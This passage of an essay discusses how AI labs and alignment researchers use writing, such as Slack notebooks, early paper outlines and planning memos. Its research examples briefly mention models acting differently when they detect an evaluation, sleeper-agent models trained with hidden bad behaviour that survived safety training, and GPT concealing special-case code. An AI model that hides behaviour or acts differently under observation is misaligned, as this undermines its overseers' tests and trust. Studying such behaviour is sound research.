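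Other employees have Slack channels like his, which they call notebooks. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, told Lenny Rachitsky on a podcast in April 2026 that a notebook is like having your own Twitter feed inside the company, where you post what you are thinking about, what is working and sometimes something provocative. Anyone can join the notebooks of people in research and other areas, and he said you can spend a lot of time absorbed in them.

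Avasare also uses his notebook to manage his team. He had recently posted about the importance of being comfortable giving up some growth to protect things like safety and users' experience. Engineers new to the team read the post and learned that they should work differently than they had at other companies. He thinks this helps keep a fast-growing organisation from drifting from its strategy. It is useful, but the new engineers are mainly learning what their manager already believes. They might contribute to his thinking if they replied that he was wrong.

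Some people do reply to leaders this way. Avasare says that after one company-wide meeting, an employee went to Amodei's notebook and objected to how he had said something, which started a big debate. According to Avasare, the company encourages this. Drew Bent, reflecting on his first year at Anthropic, wrote that internal dissent is alive and healthy, and that it often produces the documents and Slack posts that colleagues praise most.

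These accounts show that at least some employees feel able to disagree in writing. Neither Avasare nor Bent gives an example of a leader who reversed a decision because of a post, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the disagreement changes decisions. Employees also can't easily see how many of their colleagues considered objecting and decided not to. Fortune compared Amodei's bluntness with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater, and noted critics' worry that a culture with no limits on frankness can make employees more closed off.

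The most promising use of a notebook for an alignment researcher would be to show half-formed ideas to people on other teams. Kwa's project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have ended sooner if its members had shown their ideas to outsiders, and researchers could do that every week in an open notebook. But Avasare, who works on growth, speaks about research notebooks as a reader and doesn't describe a case in which a comment in one changed an experiment.

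The speakers also have an interest in how the company looks. Amodei runs it, and Avasare called its culture its "secret sauce". None of them cites a study that links a writing culture to better research, and there doesn't appear to be one. Such a study would have to separate the effect of writing from other differences between laboratories, such as money, computing power and whom they can hire.

### One engineer's view of OpenAI

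Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) describes a culture that seems to rely less on exchanging essays. French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024, worked on its coding agent Codex, and wrote the post three weeks after leaving. While he was there, the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000.

In that time he received about ten emails, because everything ran on Slack. He found Slack manageable once he had chosen his channels and notifications carefully, but he warns that anyone who isn't organised will find it incredibly distracting. Executives regularly joined in the discussions there. When he arrived and asked about the plan for the next quarter, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left.

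Employees settled many questions by building something. French-Owen recalls three or four Codex prototypes circulating before the company decided to push for a launch. A few people had built each one without asking permission. Teams then formed around the efforts that showed promise. In engineering, there was no central committee, and the team that planned to do the work usually made the decision. He admires the speed of the Codex team, which went from its first lines of code to a public product in seven weeks.

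The drawback was duplicated work. French-Owen estimates that he saw half a dozen code libraries for tasks such as managing queues, and unrelated teams often arrived at the same idea separately. A shared plan or table of projects might have prevented some of this, but it might also have discouraged people from starting. When nobody knows which idea will work, a company can reasonably fund several attempts. French-Owen credits good research managers with connecting different efforts, so part of the coordination depended on people who knew what everyone was doing.

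I wouldn't draw a sharp contrast between the two companies from these accounts. Both companies rely on Slack, and leaders at both post and reply there. Avasare and French-Owen are describing different kinds of work, and French-Owen stresses that experiences at OpenAI vary a lot between teams. He also says little about how OpenAI's alignment researchers work, except that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that he thinks it should publish more.

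### The costs of writing so much

The most obvious drawback of coordinating through documents is the time it takes to read them. If each person in a 50-person laboratory posts 200 words a week, a colleague reading at 250 words a minute can read everything in 40 minutes. With 2,500 people, the weekly total would be half a million words, which would take over 33 hours to read. Bent remembers a colleague at Anthropic who used to read every message in every Slack channel, and says no human could do that now. He calls the company's writing culture big but isn't sure how long it will last.

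Employees therefore have to choose what to read, and the software influences their choice. The podcast Chain of Thought describes Slack as an accidental store of knowledge that ranks "recency and engagement over correctness". That ranking suits a notice about tomorrow's meeting much better than a careful post about an experiment that failed eight months ago. The post may have attracted no replies, yet it could save someone on another team a month of work. Hughes and Perez's table avoids part of this problem because people can look up an experiment by name, even if they missed the original message.

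Some people at Anthropic now leave part of the reading to Claude. Slack's marketing page *Scaling Smarter* describes a channel where Claude condenses discussions from dozens of other channels into a daily briefing. According to *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*, the episode's page in Lenny's Newsletter, Avasare uses Cowork, an Anthropic product, to spot teams on Slack that are no longer coordinated.

Writing-heavy cultures probably also favour people who write easily. If colleagues most praise well-argued essays, a researcher who thinks clearly but writes slowly, or in a second language, may have less influence than her ideas deserve. None of these accounts measures this effect. Cultures that depend on talking similarly favour good speakers. French-Owen says that many capable leaders at OpenAI were not very good at presenting to the whole company, and that this mattered less there than it might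 elsewhere.

Amazon reduces the problem by treating a memo as the work of a team. Bezos wrote in the same letter that authors' names never appear on the memos, and that someone on the team needs to be a skilled writer but it doesn't have to be you. Notebooks can't work like that, because each belongs to one person and builds that person's reputation. Perez's short headings also help, because almost anyone can say what they did last and what is blocking them, and elegant prose would add nothing.

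Frank writing also becomes riskier when it can leak. In July 2025, Wired published parts of a Slack message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He seems to have kept writing frankly anyway. Seven months later, he told Patel that in a company of people you trust, you can be "entirely unfiltered". French-Owen regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. He describes OpenAI as very secretive, with several Slack workspaces that each had their own permissions, and says he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on.

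If a laboratory restricts who can read a document, fewer people can find the mistakes in it, but if access stays open, writers may protect themselves by being vague. A researcher who imagines a journalist reading her memo might write that a model "shows some evaluation-related variation" when she means that it refuses more often if it can tell it is in a test. The vague sentence is less risky if the memo leaks, but her colleagues can no longer tell what she found, and she may stop asking herself what the result was.

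Finally, debate takes time that people could spend on something else, though the argument in Amodei's notebook may have been worthwhile. A team that discusses some decisions thoroughly may also fail to discuss the most important ones. Amodei worries that someone will walk into his office with a "random half-page memo" and give him two minutes to choose between A and B, that he will pick B because he has to eat lunch, and that this will turn out to be his most consequential choice. He blames the pace, since he may have to make 30 other decisions that day and can't tell which will matter.

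Bezos's answer, in his letter for 2016, was to match the process to how easily the company could undo the decision. He thought people should make most decisions with about 70% of the information they would like to have, and that someone who disagrees can say so and then commit to the plan anyway. Alignment researchers can easily match their process to the decision in the same way. If the researcher and her supervisor disagree about which control line to test, they can run both tonight. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model based on the refusal rates she measured can't easily take the release back, so it has much better reason to ask for a six-page memo and have everyone read it in silence.

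## Writing up results early

Many researchers don't write up their experiments until the end of a project. In his talk *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, the computer scientist Simon Peyton Jones describes the typical plan as having a brilliant idea, spending months on research to back it up, and writing the paper in the two weeks before the conference deadline. He and others think researchers should start writing much earlier, but they disagree about when.

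### How early to start

The most demanding advice is to write the paper before doing the research. In *How to write a great research paper*, Peyton Jones (2015) argues that writing forces researchers to be clear, shows them what they don't understand, and gives others something to criticise. He calls writing a primary mechanism for doing research as well as reporting it. According to Konat's written summary of the talk, people who put off writing may discover later that weeks or months of programming were no use for the paper.

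Eisner (2010), in *Write the Paper First*, tells his students to spend a few days on a draft while the deadline is still weeks or months away, even if they haven't planned the experiments. They can describe the experimental design and make results tables with headings and captions but no numbers. He also wants them to show people the first two or three pages before running anything, because most readers decide whether they like a paper before they reach the results. *Writing tips*, another guide for computer scientists, suggests starting smaller, by drafting what the idea is, why it makes sense and what the plan is, then revising for months.

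Other people wait until there is something to report. *When should you stop doing science and start writing a paper?* (Wilke, 2013) recommends starting as soon as there is one result. Wilke has seen many graduate students struggle to get papers out because they can't convince themselves that they have done enough. When Perez explores a new project, he runs experiments that take a day or less. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he recommends writing these up and getting feedback on whether the idea is worth pursuing. Vinitsky asks students why they ran an experiment at all if the outcome wasn't worth writing up.

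In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda recommends starting distillation about a month before a conference deadline, by which time the researcher should be fairly convinced of the main hypotheses. He thinks people put it off because they see it as time taken from research.

How early to start writing probably depends on how long it takes to test an idea. If a student needs four months to build a system, a few days of writing beforehand could save much more time than they take. Perez can often test an idea overnight, so writing a full draft could easily take longer than finding out that the idea doesn't work. All of this advice comes from personal experience.

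### How an outline exposes a missing experiment

An early write-up changes the research mainly because the writer has to list her claims. Peyton Jones writes this list first and wants every item to be refutable. He would accept a claim to have proved that a programming language's type system is sound, but not "We study its properties", which nothing could show to be wrong. He then identifies the evidence for each claim. If the writer can't find evidence for a claim, she knows what to work on next.

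People often discover late, after they have their main results, that they need another experiment to know what is really going on or to make their point clearly. This is partly why Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper. If each experiment takes a night, discovering this four weeks before the deadline leaves time for many follow-ups, but discovering it three days before leaves time for about three.

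Suppose the researcher who is studying refusals has now tested her control line, which doesn't mention evaluations. She drafts an outline with three claims (all the numbers are invented):

| Claim | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model that it is being evaluated makes it refuse more harmful requests | Refusals rise from 70% to 82% on 1,000 requests | With the control line, refusals are at 71% |
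| The same is true of other models | Refusals rise by 6 to 15 points in four more models | The control line changes refusals by less than 2 points in each |
| The model refuses more because it notices the test | With the evaluation line, it refuses 93% of requests when its written reasoning mentions a test, and 74% when it doesn't | |

The third claim is the most interesting, and the gap between 93% and 74% would look good in a plot. But she has nothing to put in the last cell. She is comparing different requests, and a blatantly harmful request might make the model more likely both to mention a test and to refuse.

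She can check part of this with data she already has, because she ran the same 1,000 requests without the line. The model mentioned a test in response to 420 of them. Without the line, it had refused 84% of those 420 and only 60% of the other 580. Much of the gap was therefore there before she told it about an evaluation. The line raised refusals by 9 points for the 420 and by 14 points for the others, which seems to count against her claim.

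However, refusals had less room to rise among the 420 requests. The share that the model didn't refuse fell from 16% to 7%, a drop of more than half, while for the other requests it fell from 40% to 26%, or about a third. By that measure, the line had a bigger effect when the model mentioned a test. She can't tell which reading is right from the data she has, so she needs a new experiment.

She could interrupt the model's reasoning, insert either "this looks like a test" or an irrelevant remark of the same length, and let it continue. She would use the same requests in both conditions, so a difference between them couldn't be due to some requests being more blatant. The model might treat an inserted remark differently from one it wrote itself, but she would at least have a control for her third claim.

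With a month left, she can run this tonight and repeat it on other models if it works. With only two days, she will probably weaken the claim to "refusals are more common when the model mentions a test", which is true but much less interesting. A colleague could have raised the problem when she first showed them the plot, but it is easier to spot in the outline, where two of the claims have a control and the third doesn't.

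### Nanda's test and his order of drafting

Researchers also need a way to tell whether they have anything to write up. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests that they list what they have learned, review the list carefully and ideally show it to someone else. They should then ask how comfortable they would be defending the claim that they have meaningful evidence for each result, why anyone else would care, and which parts were hard to do. He admits that beginners will find this difficult to judge, and suggests that they ask someone more experienced if they can.

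He wants researchers to check that the evidence is correct before they move on to the paper. They should re-implement the critical experiments by another route if possible, and verify at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning. A researcher could write a good outline without noticing, for example, that their script miscounts partial refusals.

He then starts drafting by summarizing the project as briefly as possible. A researcher can do this by describing it aloud to someone and asking them to repeat it back, or by planning a talk about it. The aim is to find the paper's few claims, the reason each one matters, and ideally one to three key experiments for each. At this point he asks, "Could the evidence be true but the claim false?" Asking this would also have exposed the problem with the third claim, since the model could refuse 93% of those requests even if its remark about a test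 had no effect.

Nanda expands the text only after that. He goes from a few bullet points to an outline of the introduction, then to an outline of the whole paper, rough figures and finally prose, rereading and editing after each step. For each part of the outline, he asks what would go wrong without it, and cuts it if he has no good answer. As a supervisor, he finds it much easier to comment on bullet points than on eight pages of dense prose. The order probably also helps the writer, who can easily delete a bullet point but may be tempted to defend a claim after writing three pages about it.

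Tan instead puts every experiment into the document before he asks what he can claim. This is slower, but it keeps awkward results on the page while he chooses his claims. A researcher who begins with three bullet points may leave out such a result before anyone has looked at it.

Choosing the claims can also show that earlier experiments need repeating. Nanda notes that by the end of a project, people have a much better idea of which evidence is most convincing. He suggests going back to run a more decisive experiment, perhaps with more models or larger samples. *Writing a Research Paper With Me*, a guide for students, tells them to plan to run their experiments twice, first to find out which experiments they need and then to produce the results for the paper.

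### Publishing before there is a paper

Some interpretability teams publish results that they haven't turned into papers. Anthropic's team has written monthly updates, which inspired Google DeepMind's team to publish its own progress update. That update included short pieces that the team thought would interest others but that didn't meet its bar for a paper, such as replications, negative results and first steps in larger investigations.

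In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, published a post of this kind about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-describes another model's internal activity using a long list of components, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hoped that each latent would correspond to a concept people could understand, and many had worked hard on the method. But they had no list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against, so the team tested whether the method was useful for a practical task.

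The team trained detectors to recognize harmful intent in users' prompts, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including prompts with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. The standard method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The team expected a detector that used only a few latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

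They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 latents fit that data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoder also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They then cleaned up the data. They acknowledge that this probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed.

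The team decided to deprioritize fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and explore other directions, such as interpreting models that reason in writing and models deliberately built to deceive. They call their own results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also relied on other projects. One of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), matched several apparent successes of the method with simpler techniques. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both the post and that paper, so the two projects weren't entirely independent.

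Smith and colleagues credit the experiments with changing their minds, so the post is better evidence for publishing early than for writing as a way to think. Publishing it drew a serious objection from Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task, so the result was weak evidence about autoencoders in particular. Nanda replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for his change of mind, and that presenting both in the same post was awkward. Marks added that he should probably write more in public about which applications seem promising, because his views were stuck in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages".

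Writers also check informal posts less carefully. This one still has "TODO" notes where links should be. It also proposes a change to autoencoder training, meant to remove latents that are active too often. When a reader worried that this might split up real features of the model, one of the authors agreed. He said the team would probably have tested the idea more if it had been continuing this research, but thought it was better to release the idea than not. That seems reasonable for an idea that other people can test, as long as they don't mistake it for an established result.

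### When the story comes too early

Eisner tells students who run out of time that a great story with incomplete experiments is better than a sloppy draft with complete ones. He is mostly giving advice on getting papers accepted, and thinks that for most of his group's papers, readers care about the method "as long as the results look okay". He makes an exception for research in which people learn something about the world from the experiments. A lot of empirical alignment research is of this kind. Readers of a paper claiming that a model behaves better because it notices a test need to know whether the claim is true, and a clear story can't make up for a missing control. Alignment researchers could still use his empty tables without agreeing that the story matters more.

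An early story can also influence which experiments people run. Eisner wants students to work out what they need to do to support "exactly that message", which is efficient if the message is true. But someone with an outline tends to run the experiments that fill its gaps, and may never think of one that would show that the outline is wrong. A person who reposted Eisner's essay in 2025 warned about this and recommended explicit checks and negative tests.

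The project by Kantamneni and colleagues shows how easy it is to believe promising early results. They published an informal post a few months before their paper. In a later post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as "substantially more negative". They had repeatedly been "initially tricked by promising results" for sparse autoencoders, which disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative method for comparison. They admit that they really wanted autoencoders to perform better than the alternatives. Publishing early didn't stop them from correcting the story, but anyone who read only the first post could have come away too optimistic.

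Writing with a conference in mind can distort the story further. Nanda warns about people who choose questions because they look good. This applies most to those who draft the paper first, since they have the most time to think about reviewers. Eisner tells students to find out early if their idea will meet with "skepticism or yawns from reviewers". Scepticism may point to a real flaw, but reviewers' boredom is a poor reason to drop a question about whether a safety test works.

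Nanda and the people he mentors generally spend most of a project doing the best science they can, and work out how to make it appeal to a conference only near the end. If the changes they make for the conference leave the paper noticeably worse, they can undo them before posting it publicly. He acknowledges that it is easier for him to care less about publication than it is for someone who needs a first paper to get a job.

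Curiosity-driven research often can't start with an outline, because someone who is still exploring has no claims to list. Peyton Jones says writers don't need to know exactly what their main idea is until they finish, but they still need an idea to start with. Asking beginners for an outline while they are exploring could push them to invent a hypothesis, and Nanda thinks they already worry too much about not having one. Perez's short write-ups are safer at that stage, because they let a researcher report what happened without arguing for anything.

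The simplest safeguard is to look for flaws deliberately. Nanda tells writers to assume they have made a mistake, ask what it is, and run new experiments to test for any problems they notice. He considers this especially important because people who follow his advice to find a good narrative are tempted to ignore results that contradict that narrative. He also asks writers to put real effort into the methods they compare their own with, since people naturally work harder on a new technique than on a boring alternative.

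The researcher could add a column to her outline for the result that would make her drop each claim. For the third claim, she might write that she will drop it if the two inserted remarks lead to refusal rates less than 5 points apart. She should do this before running the experiment, or she could end up fitting the claim to the results. Eisner also suggests keeping a separate logbook with the results of every experiment, including those that don't fit in the paper. A co-author could then check whether the outline leaves out any inconvenient results.

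Outside readers help too, but each can read a draft fresh only once, so Peyton Jones advises using them carefully and telling them that "I got lost here" is more useful than a spelling correction. When he thinks a paper is finished, he sends it to competitors and asks whether he has described their work fairly. They often reply with helpful criticism, and they are likely to be the paper's reviewers anyway. For the refusal paper, a good reader would be someone who thinks the model is just reacting to blatant requests.

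If a reader's criticism is right, the researcher may have to go back to an earlier stage of the project, which takes time. If she gets the criticism two days before the deadline, she will be strongly tempted to decide that it is wrong.

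## When writing takes the place of research

Substitution happens when a document keeps growing while nothing outside it could change its conclusion. A researcher who keeps writing without running experiments or showing anyone her draft may never get any criticism, whereas one who waits until the deadline to share it at least gets criticism eventually.

Writing has taken the place of research when a writer stops looking for anything that would make her rewrite the document, even if it's only a two-page memo. Writing at length doesn't have to replace research. Karnofsky wrote many drafts about whether life has improved, but he chose his reading to find out where he was wrong, so one good book could overturn a draft.

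Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, described a similar test for science in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2023). He said scientists need a clear mathematical theory or data to make progress, because either gives them "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong". A colleague with a good counterexample can do the same, as in Christiano's game of proposals and failure stories.

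### How it happens

Polishing is the least harmful way for writing to take the place of research. The researcher studying refusals already has good evidence that announcing an evaluation makes a model refuse more often. If she spends a day improving her paragraph about that result, readers may benefit, but she won't learn anything. She still has no control for her claim about why the model refuses.

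People also argue about questions that a short experiment would answer. In the interview *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez recalls wondering whether tests of situational awareness (roughly, whether a model knows it is being trained or tested) were worth developing. He found this hard to discuss in the abstract because so much depended on their details. So he tried some questions on models, got an interesting result, and then had something specific to discuss. He thinks a lot of alignment research is stuck because people have talked about an area for a while without turning it into an experiment.

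He has been slow to try things himself. As an intern at DeepMind, he wanted a set of hard questions that nobody knew the answers to. He looked through large data sets of Google queries and considered more and more complicated ways of filtering them. Then a colleague asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model, and sent him some right after their meeting. They were so good that the team changed the direction of the project that week. He could have written a careful plan for filtering the queries without discovering that filtering was unnecessary.

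A writer can also mistake a well-written sentence for a true one. Suppose the researcher writes, "The model has learned to treat evaluation as a performance." This reads better than her earlier drafts, and she may believe it by the tenth rereading, even though she has measured nothing new. Readers can make the same mistake with criticism. Perez has seen junior researchers read a great critique of an idea, conclude that the idea may not be worth working on, and decide they need one to three months to figure out what to do.

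Some researchers write planning documents for ideas they could have tried in an afternoon. Perez would rather they thought, "this seems actually plausible", and did an hour-long training run. The delay feels productive because the document gets longer every day and its author can always find another paper to add.

Perez writes plans too, but they are about two pages long. They describe the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. He sends them to people whose judgement he respects, and often the most useful comment is that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. That comment can end a project, which is part of the plan's purpose.

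### What experimental researchers put first

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* breaks down Perez's weights for collaborators as follows:

| What he looks for | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas and running experiments quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Choosing the right experiments from day to day | 10% |
| Choosing the right research direction | 10% |
| Communicating ideas clearly | 5% |
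| Other qualities, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

The first two rows add up to the 70% for getting ideas to work quickly. The weights don't cover interpretability research, and they vary with a person's role. He weighs execution more heavily for junior collaborators, partly because he often sets the direction himself.

The 5% row in the table is about whether other people can quickly understand someone's Slack messages, plots and talks. Documents that clear up a team's confusion count as research direction, so we can learn little from the weights about how much writing helps people think. The weights do suggest that he would be unhappy with someone who spent a week on a document when an overnight run could have answered the question.

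Perez says that most of his tips follow from one principle, which he takes from the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt: "reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate" (*Research as a stochastic decision process*, 2018). Steinhardt used to do the easy parts of a project first, then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan and most of his work. He now starts with whatever will teach him the most per hour, which favours tasks that are likely to fail and tasks that don't take long.

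In one of his examples, a project needs both an easy task, which takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one, which takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task saves him 24 minutes on average, because there is a 10% chance that it fails and he can skip the four-hour task. Starting with the hard task saves 18 minutes on average, because there is a 60% chance that he can skip the 30-minute one. The easy task should come first, but the difference is only six minutes, and the order would reverse if the hard task took two hours.

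Writing is a tempting place to start because it almost never fails, so it feels like progress. For the same reason, finishing a section gives almost no evidence about whether the project will work. Suppose a related-work section takes eight hours and is 99% certain to succeed, while a first test of the idea takes one hour and has a 60% chance of success (invented numbers). If a failure at either step means the other can be skipped, the same calculation as before shows that starting with the section saves about half a minute on average (1% of an hour), while starting with the test saves over three hours (40% of eight hours).

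Perez thinks language models make Steinhardt's principle especially useful, because a single message to a model can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty. He advises people to start work on a new idea by sending 10 to 100 messages in a chat window. They can then add examples to the prompt, or sample many answers and keep the best, before they consider training anything. He treats reinforcement learning, which needs the most computing power and complicated code, as a last resort.

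Brando Miranda (2026) teaches a similar principle to students at Stanford under the name "vectoring", which he takes from his colleague Michael Bernstein. Students identify the biggest uncertainty in their project and reduce it first. Miranda distinguishes this from velocity, which is how fast they reduce the risk once they have picked a direction, and warns that velocity won't make up for picking the wrong one.

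Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted his approach, then completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also contributed.

His essay also describes how experiments can take the place of thinking. He has spent months trying different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. Writing a page on why each attempt failed might have saved him much of that time. He learns little from one failed experiment, because it tests only one of the many ways to carry out an idea. He now asks why something failed before he tries a variation, and he wants a solid argument that an approach is doomed before he rules it out. If he feels pessimistic about an idea but can't find such an argument, he often becomes more optimistic.

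### Whether to draft before an experiment

A researcher often has to decide whether to write out the design of an experiment before running it. In an illustrative case, writing out the design takes *d* hours and running the experiment takes *e* hours. The design is useless with probability *p*, and if it is, writing it out reveals the flaw with probability *c*.

If she runs the experiment immediately, she has a 1 − *p* chance of a useful result, so she gets (1 − *p*)/*e* useful results per hour on average. If she drafts first and fixes any flaw she catches, her chance rises to 1 − *p* + *cp*, but she spends *d* + *e* hours. Drafting first therefore gives her more information per hour when

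*c* · *p*/(1 − *p*) > *d*/*e*.

The left side is how much drafting increases her chance of a useful result, as a proportion of the chance she already had. The right side is how much it increases the time she spends. With one hour of drafting, the design has to be useless with at least these probabilities before drafting pays:

| Chance that drafting catches the flaw | Three-hour experiment | 112-hour experiment |
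|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 77% | 8.2% |

The longer experiment takes 14 eight-hour days, about as long as Kwa had spent on KataGo before he saw the corner moves. Almost anyone should spend an hour writing down what could go wrong before committing that much time. For a three-hour experiment, a researcher who is fairly confident in her design should just run it.

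The table can mislead if she applies it to a whole week of drafting, because the first hour probably catches the obvious flaws and later hours catch fewer. Suppose her design has a 50% chance of being useless, and the first hour catches 60% of flaws. The left side is then 0.6, well above the one-third she needs for a three-hour experiment. That hour lowers the chance that the design is useless to 20%. If a second hour would catch only 10% of the remaining flaws, the left side is 0.025, and she should stop writing and run the experiment. Before a 112-hour experiment, she needs only about 0.009, so the second hour would still be worth it.

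The calculation also assumes that fixing a flaw takes no time, and that she learns nothing from the experiment if she misses one. Real failures are often more informative. If she could always find the flaw from a failed run and then repeat the experiment correctly, drafting would be worthwhile only if *c* · *p* > *d*/*e*, and the threshold in the first cell would rise from 25% to 33%.

Counting hours is also hard. An experiment that runs overnight may need only half an hour of her attention. If she counts only that half hour, an hour of perfect drafting saves time only if the design has more than a 67% chance of being useless. She could also write while the experiment runs, so she hardly has to choose between them. But if she has to book scarce computing power or pay participants, counting only hours understates the loss from a useless run.

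The formula can undervalue drafting, because drafting may show the researcher that her question isn't worth answering. It gives every useful result the same value, so a quick series of pointless experiments would score well.

It also assumes that she can recognise a useless design. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses an economic model in which a person divides effort between finding new approaches and pursuing existing ones. When an approach fails, the person can't tell whether it was a bad idea or the problem is hard. A researcher whose experiment finds nothing is often in this position, and may abandon a good design or keep repeating a bad one.

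Nobody knows *p* precisely. Steinhardt calls the numbers in his examples completely made up, and sorts tasks into rough groups by how likely they are to succeed. With practice, he has become able to estimate how long a task will take with an average error of about 30%. A rough guess is enough to distinguish an experiment that takes an afternoon from one that takes three weeks.

### The dispute over argument without experiments

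The calculation doesn't help with questions for which there is no experiment to run. Researchers disagree about whether arguing about such questions leads to progress, and much of the disagreement is about the essays and comments that conceptual researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Aaronson told Filan that for decades, alignment had neither a mathematical theory nor real-world data, and that scientific progress is almost impossible without one or the other. He compared much of the early work to theology, because people were reasoning from first principles about a being far more intelligent than themselves, but said he didn't mean this derisively. He also pointed out that leading figures in the field, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, agreed that it had made little progress.

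Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related criticism in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He credited Christiano with useful conceptual contributions, but argued that progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often guided by intuition, rather than from sophisticated theory. He expected researchers to align deep learning systems in much the same way.

That comparison may not hold. Researchers trying to improve a system's performance need to find only one thing that works, and they can fail many times first. To make a powerful system safe, they have to anticipate the ways it could go wrong, perhaps including some that no existing system shows, and an experiment can't easily test for a failure that nobody has thought of.

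Filan put a version of this to Aaronson, asking about systems smart enough to anticipate what researchers are trying to do and deceive them. Aaronson replied that he expects deception to develop gradually, like other abilities, so researchers will be able to study clumsy attempts first. He mentioned a sorting program in which GPT was supposed to hide special treatment of the number five but named the relevant condition "not five". He conceded that if systems went abruptly from harmless to secretly plotting against people, he would agree with the pessimists that the problem sounds impossible.

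So the dispute depends partly on whether dangerous AI systems will resemble earlier ones. If they will, researchers can learn most of what they need from experiments. If not, people will have to reason about dangerous systems in advance, however bad people are at it.

Carlsmith defends conceptual research, though he thinks people have a weak record of judging it. He expects that on the way to safe superintelligence, people will need threat models, strategies and new ways of framing problems that nobody can test at the time. He thinks some earlier work of this kind was important, including a set of 2018 papers on how people might supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. One proposal in those papers was to have two systems debate in front of a human judge. Researchers have since been able to test such ideas.

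But he is cautiously optimistic that building AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts won't require major conceptual advances that can't be tested. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he still accepts that success may require a lot of conceptual research.

Others give argument a bigger role. A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* complains that safety-minded companies treat alignment as purely a machine learning problem, and puts the chance that they are wrong at 70%. The commenter recommends Wei Dai's writing on whether people are competent enough at philosophy to solve the rest of the problem. If they aren't, writing more philosophy may not solve it.

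Even Perez makes an exception for conceptually heavy projects. Before the work that became the sleeper agents paper, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about what kind of misbehaving model the team should build. Perez explains that experiments could give them little feedback at that point, because "the uncertainty isn't empirical". They had to decide which demonstration would be scientifically interesting. That week of thinking led to an experiment whose result no one, including Hubinger, could be sure of in advance. The team trained models with hidden bad behaviour and found that standard safety training sometimes failed to remove it.

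Some researchers think Perez relies too much on experiments. One commenter under the interview described his method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about, and expected this to produce mediocre projects that someone else would probably have done anyway. Perez answered that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thinks there are promising research agendas that too few people are carrying out, and he would give different advice if the field mainly lacked good ideas.

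Critics also object that nobody reliably checks forum arguments. One commenter on *Review AI alignment posts* says that comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum don't seem very good at engaging with the details of posts. A weak argument can then stay popular for years while people build on it without knowing it is weak. Peer review might help, but machine learning conferences tend to suit papers that improve a score on an accepted benchmark.

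In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) propose a journal for this neglected work. It would pay reviewers and publish their names. The reviewers would also write a summary to accompany each accepted paper, covering who should read it, what it contributes and its limitations. The journal would begin with foundational research, such as theories of agency and formal safety proofs, along with experiments that inform them. Aaronson is on its advisory board, which fits his view that a clear mathematical theory can take the place of data.

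Very speculative philosophy would be harder to include. One commenter argued that most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, and asked whether the journal would take work that wasn't settled even in its author's mind. The organisers replied that they would need a suitable editor and would want to know whether reviewers could improve such work. They added that a new technical journal takes a risk if it also publishes in fields with less objective standards. But they saw no point in a journal that left out the work that matters, and asked for a list of good examples.

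Defenders of conceptual work can point to arguments that led to proofs or experiments, and few critics would object to those. The harder cases are arguments that have led to neither after many years. Some of them may be right, but it is difficult to show that the field knows more because of them.

### What the last draft changed

A researcher can check her own work without settling this dispute. She can compare her latest draft with the previous one and ask whether the new one changed her beliefs, her predictions or the next experiment she will run. Tan's drafts usually pass this test, since he ends up re-running experiments. The draft in which the refusal researcher first committed herself to numbers also passes, because in writing it she worked out which results would make her drop her claim.

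If a researcher is more confident in her conclusion than she was last week, she should be able to name a new result or a serious objection she has answered since then. If she can point only to better prose, she has probably persuaded herself by rereading it.

A researcher working on a conceptual project can check whether her writing is advancing the research by looking for a claim she has withdrawn, a case she can no longer explain or an assumption she hadn't noticed before. She can also write down what would change her mind. If she can't think of anything, she should show the draft to someone who disagrees with her before she writes more.

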